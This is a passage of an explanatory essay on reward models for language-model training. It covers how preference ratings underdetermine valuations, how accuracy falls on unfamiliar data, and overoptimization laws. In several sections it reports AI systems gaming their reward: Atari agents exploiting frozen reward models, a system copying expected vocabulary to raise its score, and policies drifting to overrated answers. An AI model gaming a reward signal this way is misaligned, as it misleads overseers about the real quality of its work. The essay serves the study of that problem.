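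A choice between four answers shows how the same ratings can fit different valuations. A safe answer is worth 0.5, a good one is worth 1, and a bad one and a useless one are both worth 0. Evaluators judge 1,000 pairs of answers from a starting policy that gives the safe answer half the time, the good and bad answers once in 2,000 times each, and the useless answer the rest of the time. There is about a 14% chance that neither the good answer nor the bad one appears in any pair. In that case, a reward function that swaps their values fits the ratings exactly as well as the true one.

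If training returns the swapped version, a KL penalty with λ = 0.05 allows the policy to give the bad answer 96% of the time. The policy's average score rises to 0.98 while its average true value falls from 0.25 to 0.02. Huang and colleagues propose adding a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. At the same strength, the reward model is still just as wrong, but the policy mostly gives the safe answer. It gives the bad answer only 0.5% of the time and has an average true value of about 0.50.

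Doubling the KL penalty would also reduce the bad answer's share, to 13%. But a stronger penalty also limits how much the policy improves when the reward model is right. Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate case in which no strength of KL penalty works well.

A KL penalty works better if enormous errors are extremely rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a score as the true value plus an error. If the error is independent of the true value and both are light-tailed, meaning that extreme values become exponentially rare, the true value can rise without limit as developers relax the penalty. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous average score without improving its answers, because it can give a hugely overrated answer so rarely that its KL divergence stays near zero.

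Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both looked mostly light-tailed. For one of them, they searched for text with an especially high score. Using the best text they found in 1% of responses would add 13.35 to the KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the average score. That is reassuring about those models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of true value.

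### What settles the choice in practice

When several valuations fit the ratings equally well, other parts of the training procedure determine which one the model learns. In the two-feature example, training moves the head only along the differences between chosen and rejected plans. Those differences all point in the direction (1, 1), so both weights change by the same amount. A head that starts at (0.5, −0.5) ends at (1, 0), which is the valuation x₁, while one that starts at (−0.5, 0.5) ends at (0, 1), which is x₂. Developers often set the starting weights at random, so chance could determine whether the model scores plans on how careful they sound or on how well they turn out.

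Pretraining can also determine which valuation the model learns. Suppose the pretrained network represents how careful a plan sounds (x₁) with numbers ten times as large as those for how well it would turn out (x₂). Training then moves the head's weights in the direction (10, 1), so if they start at zero, the model ends with the valuation (100x₁ + x₂)/101. The plan at (3, 0) scores 2.97, close to the 3 it would score if only x₁ counted.

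Regularization, which penalizes large weights, also affects which valuation the model learns. A slight penalty on the squares of the weights leads to equal weights from any starting point, so the new plan scores 1.5. A penalty on their absolute sizes rules out 2x₁ − x₂ and 2x₂ − x₁ but penalizes x₁ and x₂ equally. The network's architecture matters too, because it determines the shape of the predictions beyond the data, such as the straight lines that Xu and colleagues found.

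Networks also tend to learn simple features before complicated ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified kind of network can learn a misleading feature faster than the one that matters if the misleading feature is common and strong enough. A reward model can pick up how careful a plan sounds from the wording alone, but it would need knowledge of insects and crops to predict how well the plan would turn out.

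D'Amour and colleagues tested how much such arbitrary choices matter in systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They changed details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The resulting models were equally accurate on familiar data but behaved differently on tests designed to probe them. Eisenstein and colleagues found much the same with 25 reward models. If the training data had favored one wrong answer, the models should all have failed in the same way.

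Reward models built on different pretrained models differ more, and more systematically. Besides the contrast between "freedom" and "love", Christian and colleagues found that Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher as answers to "the greatest thing ever", while Gemma-based ones favored words about care, loyalty and sanctity.

Some of these choices are reasonable. A pretrained network that gives paraphrases similar representations sensibly settles many questions about wording that the ratings leave open. Equal weights are a reasonable hedge if x₁ and x₂ are equally likely to be what people want, because the score of 1.5 is then off by at most 1.5. A default is reasonable when there is some reason to think it matches what people value. Doing well on familiar pairs is not such a reason, since all the candidates do that. In the gene-release case, a preference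 for simple features probably favors the wrong valuation.

### Whether exceptions in real data are enough

Real features are rarely perfectly correlated. Some rated plans sound careful but are plainly bad, and others sound clumsy but are good. In the example, one such plan was enough to distinguish between the valuations. Noisy ratings would require more of these plans, but large collections contain tens of thousands of pairs.

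Experiments can partly answer how many exceptions training needs. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. The mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. A task with keys and chests also needed about 10% exceptions, while one with cheese on a dish needed only 1%.

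They also prove that a few exceptions may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and only 1% of cases tell two goals apart, pursuing the wrong goal lowers the average reward by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible result can therefore end with either goal. Similarly, a reward model that judged plans by how careful they sound could order 99% of pairs correctly, and ordinary disagreement among evaluators could easily hide its errors on the remaining 1%.

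Choosing the training cases deliberately works better than drawing them at random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that search for mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result. With the most capable version, which could calculate that result exactly, policies learned the right goal in all three tasks even when exceptions made up 1 in 100,000 of the original cases. But these experiments trained policies rather than reward models, and the reward was correct in every maze. Developers of a reward model would need evaluators who judge the exceptional cases correctly.

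More data of the same kind may not be enough either. If evaluators' choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the model could represent what they cared about, a model trained on unlimited ratings would give no weight to an irrelevant feature, as long as that feature sometimes varied separately from the relevant ones. Real training may not meet these conditions. For example, evaluators might always choose the better plan while regularization limits the size of the weights. The model can then lower its loss by putting some weight on an irrelevant but correlated feature, because this widens the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected plans.

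*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyzes direct preference optimization, the method behind implicit reward models, for a simple class of policies. It finds that reliance on irrelevant features can persist even with unlimited data. This reliance can arise because an irrelevant feature is more common in chosen answers, or because differences in that feature correlate with differences in a relevant one.

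One remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant ways. A tie between plans at (3, 1) and (1, 1) pushes the weight on x₁ toward zero, because any nonzero weight would give the plans different scores.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) tested ties on a small Llama model that had to recommend hotels. Quality depended on price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, were correlated with quality in training, but those correlations were reversed in the test. The model picked the better hotel 74.6% of the time with 500 randomly chosen ties and 92.1% of the time with the 500 ties on which the original model's scores differed most. In another task, where safe answers usually contained more emoji in training and fewer in the test, the figures were 59.3% and 68.4%.

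To build these ties, the researchers had to know which details were irrelevant. A discussion under the post *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* covers the case where developers can tell only that answers look equally good after careful study. Ties can then remove the influence of superficial appearances, but they cannot make a model's judgments better than the careful judgments used to build them. To build a tie between two gene-release plans, someone would have to know that the plans would turn out equally well.

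## How accurate reward models are on unfamiliar prompts, answers and subjects

Researchers usually test a reward model by counting how many pairs of answers it ranks correctly, where guessing gets 50%. On pairs like those in its training data, a typical model gets only 70% to 80%, partly because the people who rate the answers disagree with each other. On unfamiliar pairs, accuracy can stay the same or fall to 50%, depending on how the pairs differ from the training data.

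### New languages and scrambled words

In an early study, LeVine and colleagues took a reward model for English summaries from the open-source project OpenAssistant and tested it on translated texts, translated summaries or both. The table shows the results averaged over French, Spanish and German.

| Text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
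| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated model's scores imply 88% confidence, it is right about 88% of the time. To calculate the calibration error, LeVine and colleagues sorted the judgments into ten groups by confidence, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

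Translating the texts lowered accuracy by 2 points, while translating the summaries lowered it by almost 7. The researchers saw the same pattern when they inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. Even when the original text was reduced to random words, accuracy fell less than they expected.

They did not test why changes to the answers mattered more, but the formula suggests a reason. Both summaries are of the same text, so if translating that text lowers both scores by 3, the difference between them stays the same and the verdict doesn't change. Translating the summaries can move each score by a different amount, so the verdict can change. The worse summary is also often garbled or vague enough to spot without reading the original.

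Lightly scrambling the summaries made the model overconfident, because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell too, and the model ended up better calibrated than on normal summaries. A gene-release plan in fluent English would give the model even less reason to lower its confidence than a lightly scrambled summary does.

A reward model that barely reacts to the prompt will fail when the prompt determines which answer is better, even though it may look robust. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests for this failure. For each of 1,097 requests, language models wrote four answers that differed in qualities such as formality, length and technicality. They then rewrote the request in four ways, so that each version suited only one of the answers. For example, a request to define armed robbery became a request for a precise legal definition in one version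 and for a talk to teenagers at a community safety workshop in another.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best one picked the right answer out of four 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On pairs, the best accuracy was 69.97%. These are poor results for models that do well on standard tests, but the models were tested on new preferences, not new outcomes. Every answer in the example describes the same familiar crime, and almost anyone could say which one would suit teenagers.

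### From one collection of ratings to another

Lin and colleagues tested five shifts. In three, they trained reward models on one collection of ratings and tested them on five others, which changed the prompts, answers and evaluators together. In the other two, they tested these changes separately, using new answers to familiar prompts in one and new prompts of a familiar kind in the other (news articles to summarize instead of Reddit posts).

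The reported mean drop of 3% and maximum of 7% are how far implicit reward models trailed explicit ones on unfamiliar data. Both kinds lost much more accuracy in moving from familiar to unfamiliar data. Across three language models and the three shifts between whole collections, explicit reward models lost 3 to 14 points of accuracy, with an average of 10, and implicit ones lost 7 to 19, with an average of 13.

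The results for explicit reward models built on Gemma-2B, the smallest language model, show how unevenly accuracy falls. Each row is a training collection and each column is a test collection.

| | UltraFeedback | Arena | HH-RLHF | Nectar | WebGPT | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 74.4% | 58.0% | 69.7% | 62.2% | 62.5% |
| Arena | 66.2% | 74.1% | 54.2% | 67.8% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
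| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 67.4% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 59.5% | 55.2% |

The model trained on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 judged the answers, was 3 points less accurate on Arena, where users of a public chatbot site judged them. A model trained on Arena itself did no better there, so the drop reflects how hard Arena's pairs are to judge rather than the change of data. UltraFeedback is also about 15 times larger than Arena, which probably helped the first model. The Arena model got only 54.2% on HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgments from the AI company Anthropic, while a model trained on HH-RLHF got 70.4%. Arena's ratings therefore lacked most of the information that a model could learn from HH-RLHF's.

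It is therefore fairer to compare a transferred model's accuracy with that of a model trained on the target collection than with its own accuracy on new pairs from its original collection. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reports the accuracies needed for this comparison, for collections about helpfulness and harmlessness. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on NVIDIA's collection, got 79.3% on new pairs from that collection and 61.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. A model trained on Anthropic's pairs got 72.6% on them, so training on different data accounts for about 12 of the 18 points lost.

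Accuracy fell by an average of 5.2 points across all 24 combinations of training collection, test collection and language model. The drop was about 8 points for helpfulness, which implies only about 2 for harmlessness. Perhaps judgments of what is harmful differ less between collections than judgments of what is helpful.

Some of the loss may reflect a difference in what Anthropic's and NVIDIA's evaluators wanted, rather than model error. If the two groups did want different things, a model that reproduced one group's judgments perfectly would still lose points on the other's. The collections also differ in prompt length and in how they recorded preferences, and the study does not separate these causes. The losses can be much worse when the subject changes completely, as when the math-trained models of Razin and colleagues fell to chance on chat and code.

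### What a random test split hides

Developers usually test a finished reward model on pairs they set aside at random. Those pairs come from the same language models and evaluators as the training pairs, so a reward model can do well on them for bad reasons.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested whether reward models memorize their training pairs, using two collections. PRISM has 57,900 pairs, with answers from 21 language models, and the English part of the collection they call COMMUNITY has 137,000. For each collection, the researchers trained a small Llama model 25 times on different subsets of the users, so that every pair was in the training data for 20 runs and missing from the other 5. If the model gave the right choice a much higher probability in the 20 runs than in the 5, they concluded that it had memorized the pair instead of learning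 a rule that covered it.

In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors of a reward model's performance was which language model had written each answer. The reward models had learned that answers from some language models usually win, and they scored those models' answers higher in new pairs too. This often matched the users' choices, but the reward models did much worse on pairs missing from training in which the user had preferred an answer from a less popular language model.

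In COMMUNITY, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the rest in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. The most significant difference was that nearly all of the less educated users had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

The reward models also relied on simple rules, such as preferring longer answers to shorter ones and compliance to refusal. They memorized the exceptions in their training data and applied the rules to unseen pairs. These rules could mislead a reward model on a request to plan a gene release, where the best answer might be a refusal or a two-line warning.

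These associations don't prove what happens inside the networks, and five runs per unseen pair give noisy estimates. Most runs used a model with only a billion parameters, although a smaller set with a larger Llama led to the same conclusions. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole language models or whole groups of users when testing. They point to *RewardBench 2*, a 2025 benchmark on which reward models did markedly worse after its makers removed prompts similar to those in common training data.

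Reward models with similar average accuracy can also differ in which qualities they recognize. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, trained simple classifiers to predict six qualities of an answer from a reward model's representation of it. Average accuracy was almost the same for two reward models built on small Gemma models, at 74.4% and 74.6%. Accuracy at telling harmful answers from harmless ones was 54.5% for the first and 74.0% for the second.

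### From easy problems to hard ones

The best evidence that reward models can extrapolate usefully comes from mathematics. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained reward models only on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, then had them score solutions to problems from levels 4 and 5. Most of the models learned from labels that marked each step of a solution as right or wrong, and they judged each step separately. People had supplied the labels in one of the two training sets.

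The researchers used the scores in a weighted vote. A language model writes many solutions to the same problem, and each solution counts as a vote for its final answer, with more weight if the reward model scores it highly. With 1,024 solutions per problem and a model of 34 billion parameters, this method got 52.5% of 500 test problems right. Unweighted votes among 256 solutions, from models of the same size that had also trained only on easy problems, got at most 46.0%. The reward models helped more on hard problems than on easy ones.

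Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on introductory programming problems and had it choose among 16 attempts at each interview-level problem. The share of problems solved completely rose from 3.3% with one attempt to 10.7%. On competition problems, the number solved completely rose from 0 to 3 out of 100.

The gains from reinforcement learning were smaller. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward model's scores were the only reward for hard problems. The policy solved 14.9% of the hard problems before training and 16.0% after. A policy trained only on easy problems solved 15.3%. The test had roughly 270 hard problems, so each percentage point is about three problems. Overall, the policy reached 34.0%, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier method trained on all five levels, but most of its improvement was on easy problems.

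Mathematics suits extrapolation from easy problems to hard ones unusually well, because a step of algebra is correct for the same reason in both, and a long solution is largely a chain of such steps. But a plan to release genetically modified insects might consist entirely of sensible steps and still end badly because of how the insects respond.

A related line of work starts with poor verdicts instead of easy problems. In weak-to-strong generalization, a small model plays the part of evaluators who cannot judge reliably. It labels the training pairs, and a larger model learns from its labels. Researchers then compare the larger model with one of the same size that learned from correct labels:

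share of the gap recovered = (student − small model) / (same-sized model with correct labels − small model).

If the small model gets 60%, the student 65% and the model with correct labels 70%, the student has recovered half the gap. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) applies this measure to reward models, using comparisons from the data for ChatGPT. Extra training in text generation on the same data raised the recovered share by about 10–20%. Adding another technique brought the total to about 30–40%, close to the study's results for ordinary language tasks and chess puzzles. A student can therefore predict preferences more accurately than the small model that taught it, but most of the gap remains.

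*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* repeats the experiment with newer models, then tests them on unfamiliar datasets. On NVIDIA's pairs, a Llama student recovered 32% of the gap, while a Qwen student did worse than its own teacher. On unfamiliar datasets, the simplest method of training on a small model's labels lowered scores by an average of 1.2 points, while the change of dataset lowered them by 5.2 points even with correct labels. More accurate labels for the same kind of pairs would therefore have removed only a small part of the loss.

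Long tasks are a newer concern, because a system that works for hours produces far more than one answer to judge. *MemoryRewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge how well a language model manages its memory over a long task. It concentrates on generative reward models, which output judgments as text, because its researchers think only this kind might be able to evaluate memory. Most of the measurements in this section instead come from models that output a single number.

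### Training reward models to transfer

Several methods are meant to preserve or improve a reward model's performance outside its training data. One addresses damage that training can do to the pretrained network. The new final layer starts with random weights, and adjusting the whole network to suit it can distort representations that would have been useful on unfamiliar inputs.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the language model's original output layer alongside the new one. The network has to go on predicting text while it learns preferences:

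total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss,

where α sets the balance between the two. The version that worked best trains the network to write the answers that evaluators chose. The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on Gemma-2B, first on pairs like the training data and then on two unfamiliar test sets.

| Rated pairs | Method | Familiar pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
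|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Preference loss only | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | With text-generation loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Preference loss only | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | With text-generation loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The gains are mostly larger on unfamiliar pairs than on familiar ones. Training on 40,000 pairs with the extra loss gave better results on both unfamiliar test sets than training on 400,000 pairs without it. The pretrained network does need to adapt, but not too much. Leaving it completely unchanged worked badly, scoring only 66.4% on HHH-Alignment after 400,000 pairs.

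*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reaches a similar conclusion with a more direct method that penalizes the network when its final representations move away from the pretrained ones. For a Llama student trained on a small model's labels for NVIDIA's pairs, the penalty raised accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs from 54.4% to 61.2%. With Qwen, accuracy on the same transfer fell from 59.4% to 56.8%. Methods like this may also preserve biases from pretraining, such as the contrast between "freedom" and "love".

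Another approach is to collect more detailed ratings. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, describes a network with two output layers. One learns from ordinary choices between answers, and the other learns to predict separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Because the layers share a representation, the detailed ratings also affect the ordinary score. In the earlier example, a separate rating for how well a plan turned out would help to distinguish its outcome from how careful it sounds, if evaluators could supply such a rating.

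On RewardBench, a standard collection of test pairs, the new method raised Gemma-2B's average accuracy from 68.2% to 72.8% with 400,000 ordinary training pairs, and from 64.2% to 71.0% with 40,000. The best version of the text-generation loss reached 71.5% and 69.5%, so the new method's further gain is modest. On the benchmark's harder chat pairs, the new method scored 45.5% with the larger training set, up from 38.0% but still worse than guessing.

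Zhang and colleagues also used the scores to choose among up to 405 answers to prompts from a different source than the training data. With Gemma-2B and the older text-generation loss, the gold score fell as the number of answers grew, but with their own method it kept rising. With a larger Mistral model, the gold score showed no clear decline under the older method.

Domain-invariant training uses unrated examples from the area where developers want the model to work. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) describes a version called DIAL, which adds a second output layer, the critic, that learns to distinguish the network's representations of rated examples from those of unrated ones. The network learns preferences from the rated examples as usual, but it is also trained to make the two sets of representations hard for the critic to tell apart.

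The reasoning behind DIAL is a bound on the error in the new area:

error on new area ≤ error on rated area + (K/2) × W.

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the examples in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. K limits how quickly the score can change as an example moves. If the two sets lie close together and the score changes gradually, a model that does well on one should also do well on the other.

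Wu and Choudhury tested four kinds of transfer with Gemma-2B and included the text-generation loss for comparison. The last column of the table is for a model trained on ratings from the new area itself. The last row gives the rank correlation with human grades, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Trained on → tested on | Preference loss only | Text-generation loss | DIAL | Ratings from the new area |
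|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 61% | 66% | 66% |
| Formal rewrites → original Reddit posts | 67% | 65% | 70% | 73% |
| 10 safety examples → the full collection | 84% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| Short arguments → long student essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

For new languages, DIAL did as well as a model with ratings in those languages. For essays, it closed only a small part of the gap. The text-generation loss, which was very helpful in Yang and colleagues' tests, worsened results in three of the four rows.

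This pattern makes sense because a translation changes how an answer looks but not its quality, so a network can safely ignore the difference between languages. But a long essay can succeed or fail in ways that a short argument cannot, such as by drifting from its point halfway through. Making the network's representations of essays and arguments look alike therefore does not ensure that good essays end up near good arguments.

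This could do harm with gene releases. Developers could easily collect unrated gene-release plans and train a network to represent them like plans for keeping slugs off lettuces. A careful-sounding release plan would then be represented like the careful-sounding slug plans and get a high score. But the score should depend on the difference between killing slugs in a garden and altering a wild population, and the critic would have pushed the network to ignore that difference.

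### Outcomes that nobody could label

A fixed test set contains only outcomes that someone could judge. Sun and colleagues could test reward models on hard mathematics because the problems had known answers, and Wu and Choudhury could test theirs on long essays because people had already graded the essays.

The selection often goes further. NVIDIA's researchers discarded pairs on which their evaluators disagreed widely, and *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* leaves out pairs whose answers had equal ratings. Test sets also consist of answers collected in advance, not ones that a policy found by searching for high scores. Accuracy on these sets is only loosely related to how well a policy performs after training.

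The drop of about 5 points between collections may not help predict how accurate reward models are on outcomes without labels. Guessing a drop of 10 or 15 points for stranger outcomes would be reasonable if the things that stop people from judging an outcome didn't affect the reward model. But for a gene release, the reward model has only the same uninformative text that people have, plus whatever its network learned in pretraining.

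Someone could watch the results of two release plans for twenty years, label the pair, and add it to a test set. By then, evaluators could also have rated similar releases, and developers could have trained reward models on those ratings. The test would measure accuracy on a kind of outcome people had already learned to judge, but developers would need the score before anyone had seen a release.

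## What happens when a system searches for high scores

Policy training and best-of-n search both favor the answers that the reward model scores highest. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a search finds both kinds. The most overrated answers are usually unlike any that people have rated, because the reward model usually makes its largest errors on such unfamiliar answers. A search can therefore end up with mostly unfamiliar answers even if the policy rarely wrote them at the start.

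### How selection favors unfamiliar answers

Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is the true quality plus a normally distributed error that is independent of quality. The error has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on familiar answers and 2 on unfamiliar ones. One answer in 100 is unfamiliar, and unfamiliar answers are as good on average as familiar ones.

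Variances of independent quantities add up. Scores of familiar answers therefore have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.12, while scores of unfamiliar answers have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of 2.24. A score of 4 is 3.58 standard deviations above the mean for a familiar answer but only 1.79 for an unfamiliar one. The chances of scoring higher than that are 0.0173% and 3.68%. In a million answers, this gives

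familiar: 990,000 × 0.0173% ≈ 172,
unfamiliar: 10,000 × 3.68% ≈ 368.

Unfamiliar answers make up 1% of the million but 368 / (172 + 368) = 68% of those that score above 4.

They are also worse than familiar answers with the same score. For bell curves centered on zero, Gao and colleagues prove that

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

A familiar answer that scores exactly 4 has an expected quality of 4 × 1/1.25 = 3.2. For an unfamiliar answer with the same score, it is 4 × 1/5 = 0.8. The table repeats the calculation for other scores.

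| Score | Share unfamiliar | Expected quality if familiar | Expected quality if unfamiliar | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 7% | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.27 |
| 4 | 38% | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 90% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 99.6% | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.21 |

(The share at exactly 4 is lower than the share above 4 because the highest scores belong almost entirely to unfamiliar answers.)

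Among familiar answers, and among unfamiliar ones, a higher score always means a better answer. When the two groups are combined, quality peaks at about 2.45 for scores near 3.5 and then falls by half, because unfamiliar answers replace familiar ones. Quality rises again beyond a score of about 5.5, but only by 0.2 points for each extra point of score.

A light search would rarely run into this problem. Only about one answer in 1,850 scores above 4, so a best-of-16 search has less than a 1% chance of finding one. Reinforcement learning is riskier because the policy learns from what it finds. If the policy gets high scores for gene-release plans that sound unusually careful, it will write more of them, and soon its plans will sound more careful than any the evaluators read. The share of unfamiliar answers will then rise above 1%.

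### Early cases in video games

Researchers saw this happen in games before they measured it in language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games without seeing the score. A reward model learned from comparisons of clips one or two seconds long, and the agent learned from the reward model. Normally the comparisons continued throughout training, so the reward model kept learning as the agent's behavior changed.

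In one variation, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. On Pong, a table tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong misses most balls, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few winning shots.

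In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze reward models from the end of successful training runs and used each one to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than one whose reward model had learned alongside it, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the reward model's scores rose sharply while the game's own score fell sharply.

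These reward models had learned from thousands of comparisons, including comparisons of skilled play. But the new agents learned differently and found loopholes that the earlier agents had not exploited. Whether the training data covers a behavior therefore depends on which agent did the exploring. Ibarz and colleagues found that exploitation lasted only when the reward model was frozen, because new comparisons could correct a model that was still being trained.

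### The overoptimization laws

Gao and colleagues turned such anecdotes into a measurement by using a gold reward model as the true judge. They found that the gold score depends in a regular way on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. They measure the distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n,

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d(α − β log d).

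R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficient α measures how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly the curve bends downward as the search continues. Both coefficients depend on the reward model and the search method.

Under best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. For example, with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The gain is 1.25 at that point and still 1.16 with 60,000 answers. Best-of-n can't easily push d much higher, because its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, whereas in reinforcement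 learning the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula must be wrong very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Both laws describe averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water.

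| Answers searched | Content of the winning answer | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels and their moisture | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | A thing for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search found the right answer early but later replaced it with a tornado. The gold model is also an imperfect judge, since it scored the pothole higher than the sponge.

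Gao and colleagues attribute α and β to different kinds of error, which they name after types of Goodhart's law (the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target). In regressional Goodhart, random noise in the scores reduces α because the search partly selects answers that scored too high by chance. If the noise followed a bell curve of fixed width, quality would still rise with the score, as it does within each group in the worked example. They therefore attribute the fall in quality mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the search leaves the range of the training data and the patterns the reward model learned no longer hold. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

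### What changes the curve

Larger reward models are less prone to overoptimization. As the number of parameters grew, β fell smoothly, and in reinforcement learning α hardly changed. Enlarging the policy made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the laws may break down once policies can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which they thought their own could not do.

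Training on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though α and β showed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't.

Aouad and colleagues have since found a simple rule for the effect of data. If a developer stops each search at its best point, the gain in true quality grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%. For their smallest reward models, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality. A rule in which quality grows with √M explained 80.3%. (One based on log M did almost as well as the best rule, at 99.0%.)

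The rule's derivation assumes that answers are independent draws from a bell curve. The best of m draws is typically about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, and M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, so the data limit the possible gain to about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. Separately, a policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most √(2K), even with a perfect reward model. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Allowing more risks overoptimization, and allowing less wastes some of the data. Because the argument treats answers as independent, it does not account for generalization to new answers.

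In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early, because it limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but didn't change its gold score at a given distance. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, a large enough penalty eliminated overoptimization, but the policy then improved much less. When they combined several reward models, a penalty one-twentieth as large was enough.

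Quality also rises and then falls without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods such as direct preference optimization, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted those results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as their formula, so the evidence is stronger for the general shape than for the exact formula.

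Not every imperfect reward model produces this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks answers perfectly, so searching harder does no damage. The paper also cites work showing that quality can fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In another case it describes, changing a prompt raised a system's score for matching the expected explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system had merely copied their vocabulary and was no better at identifying defects. The effect of searching harder depends on whether the reward model's errors favor the kinds of answers that the search can reach.

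### When a KL penalty buys score without quality

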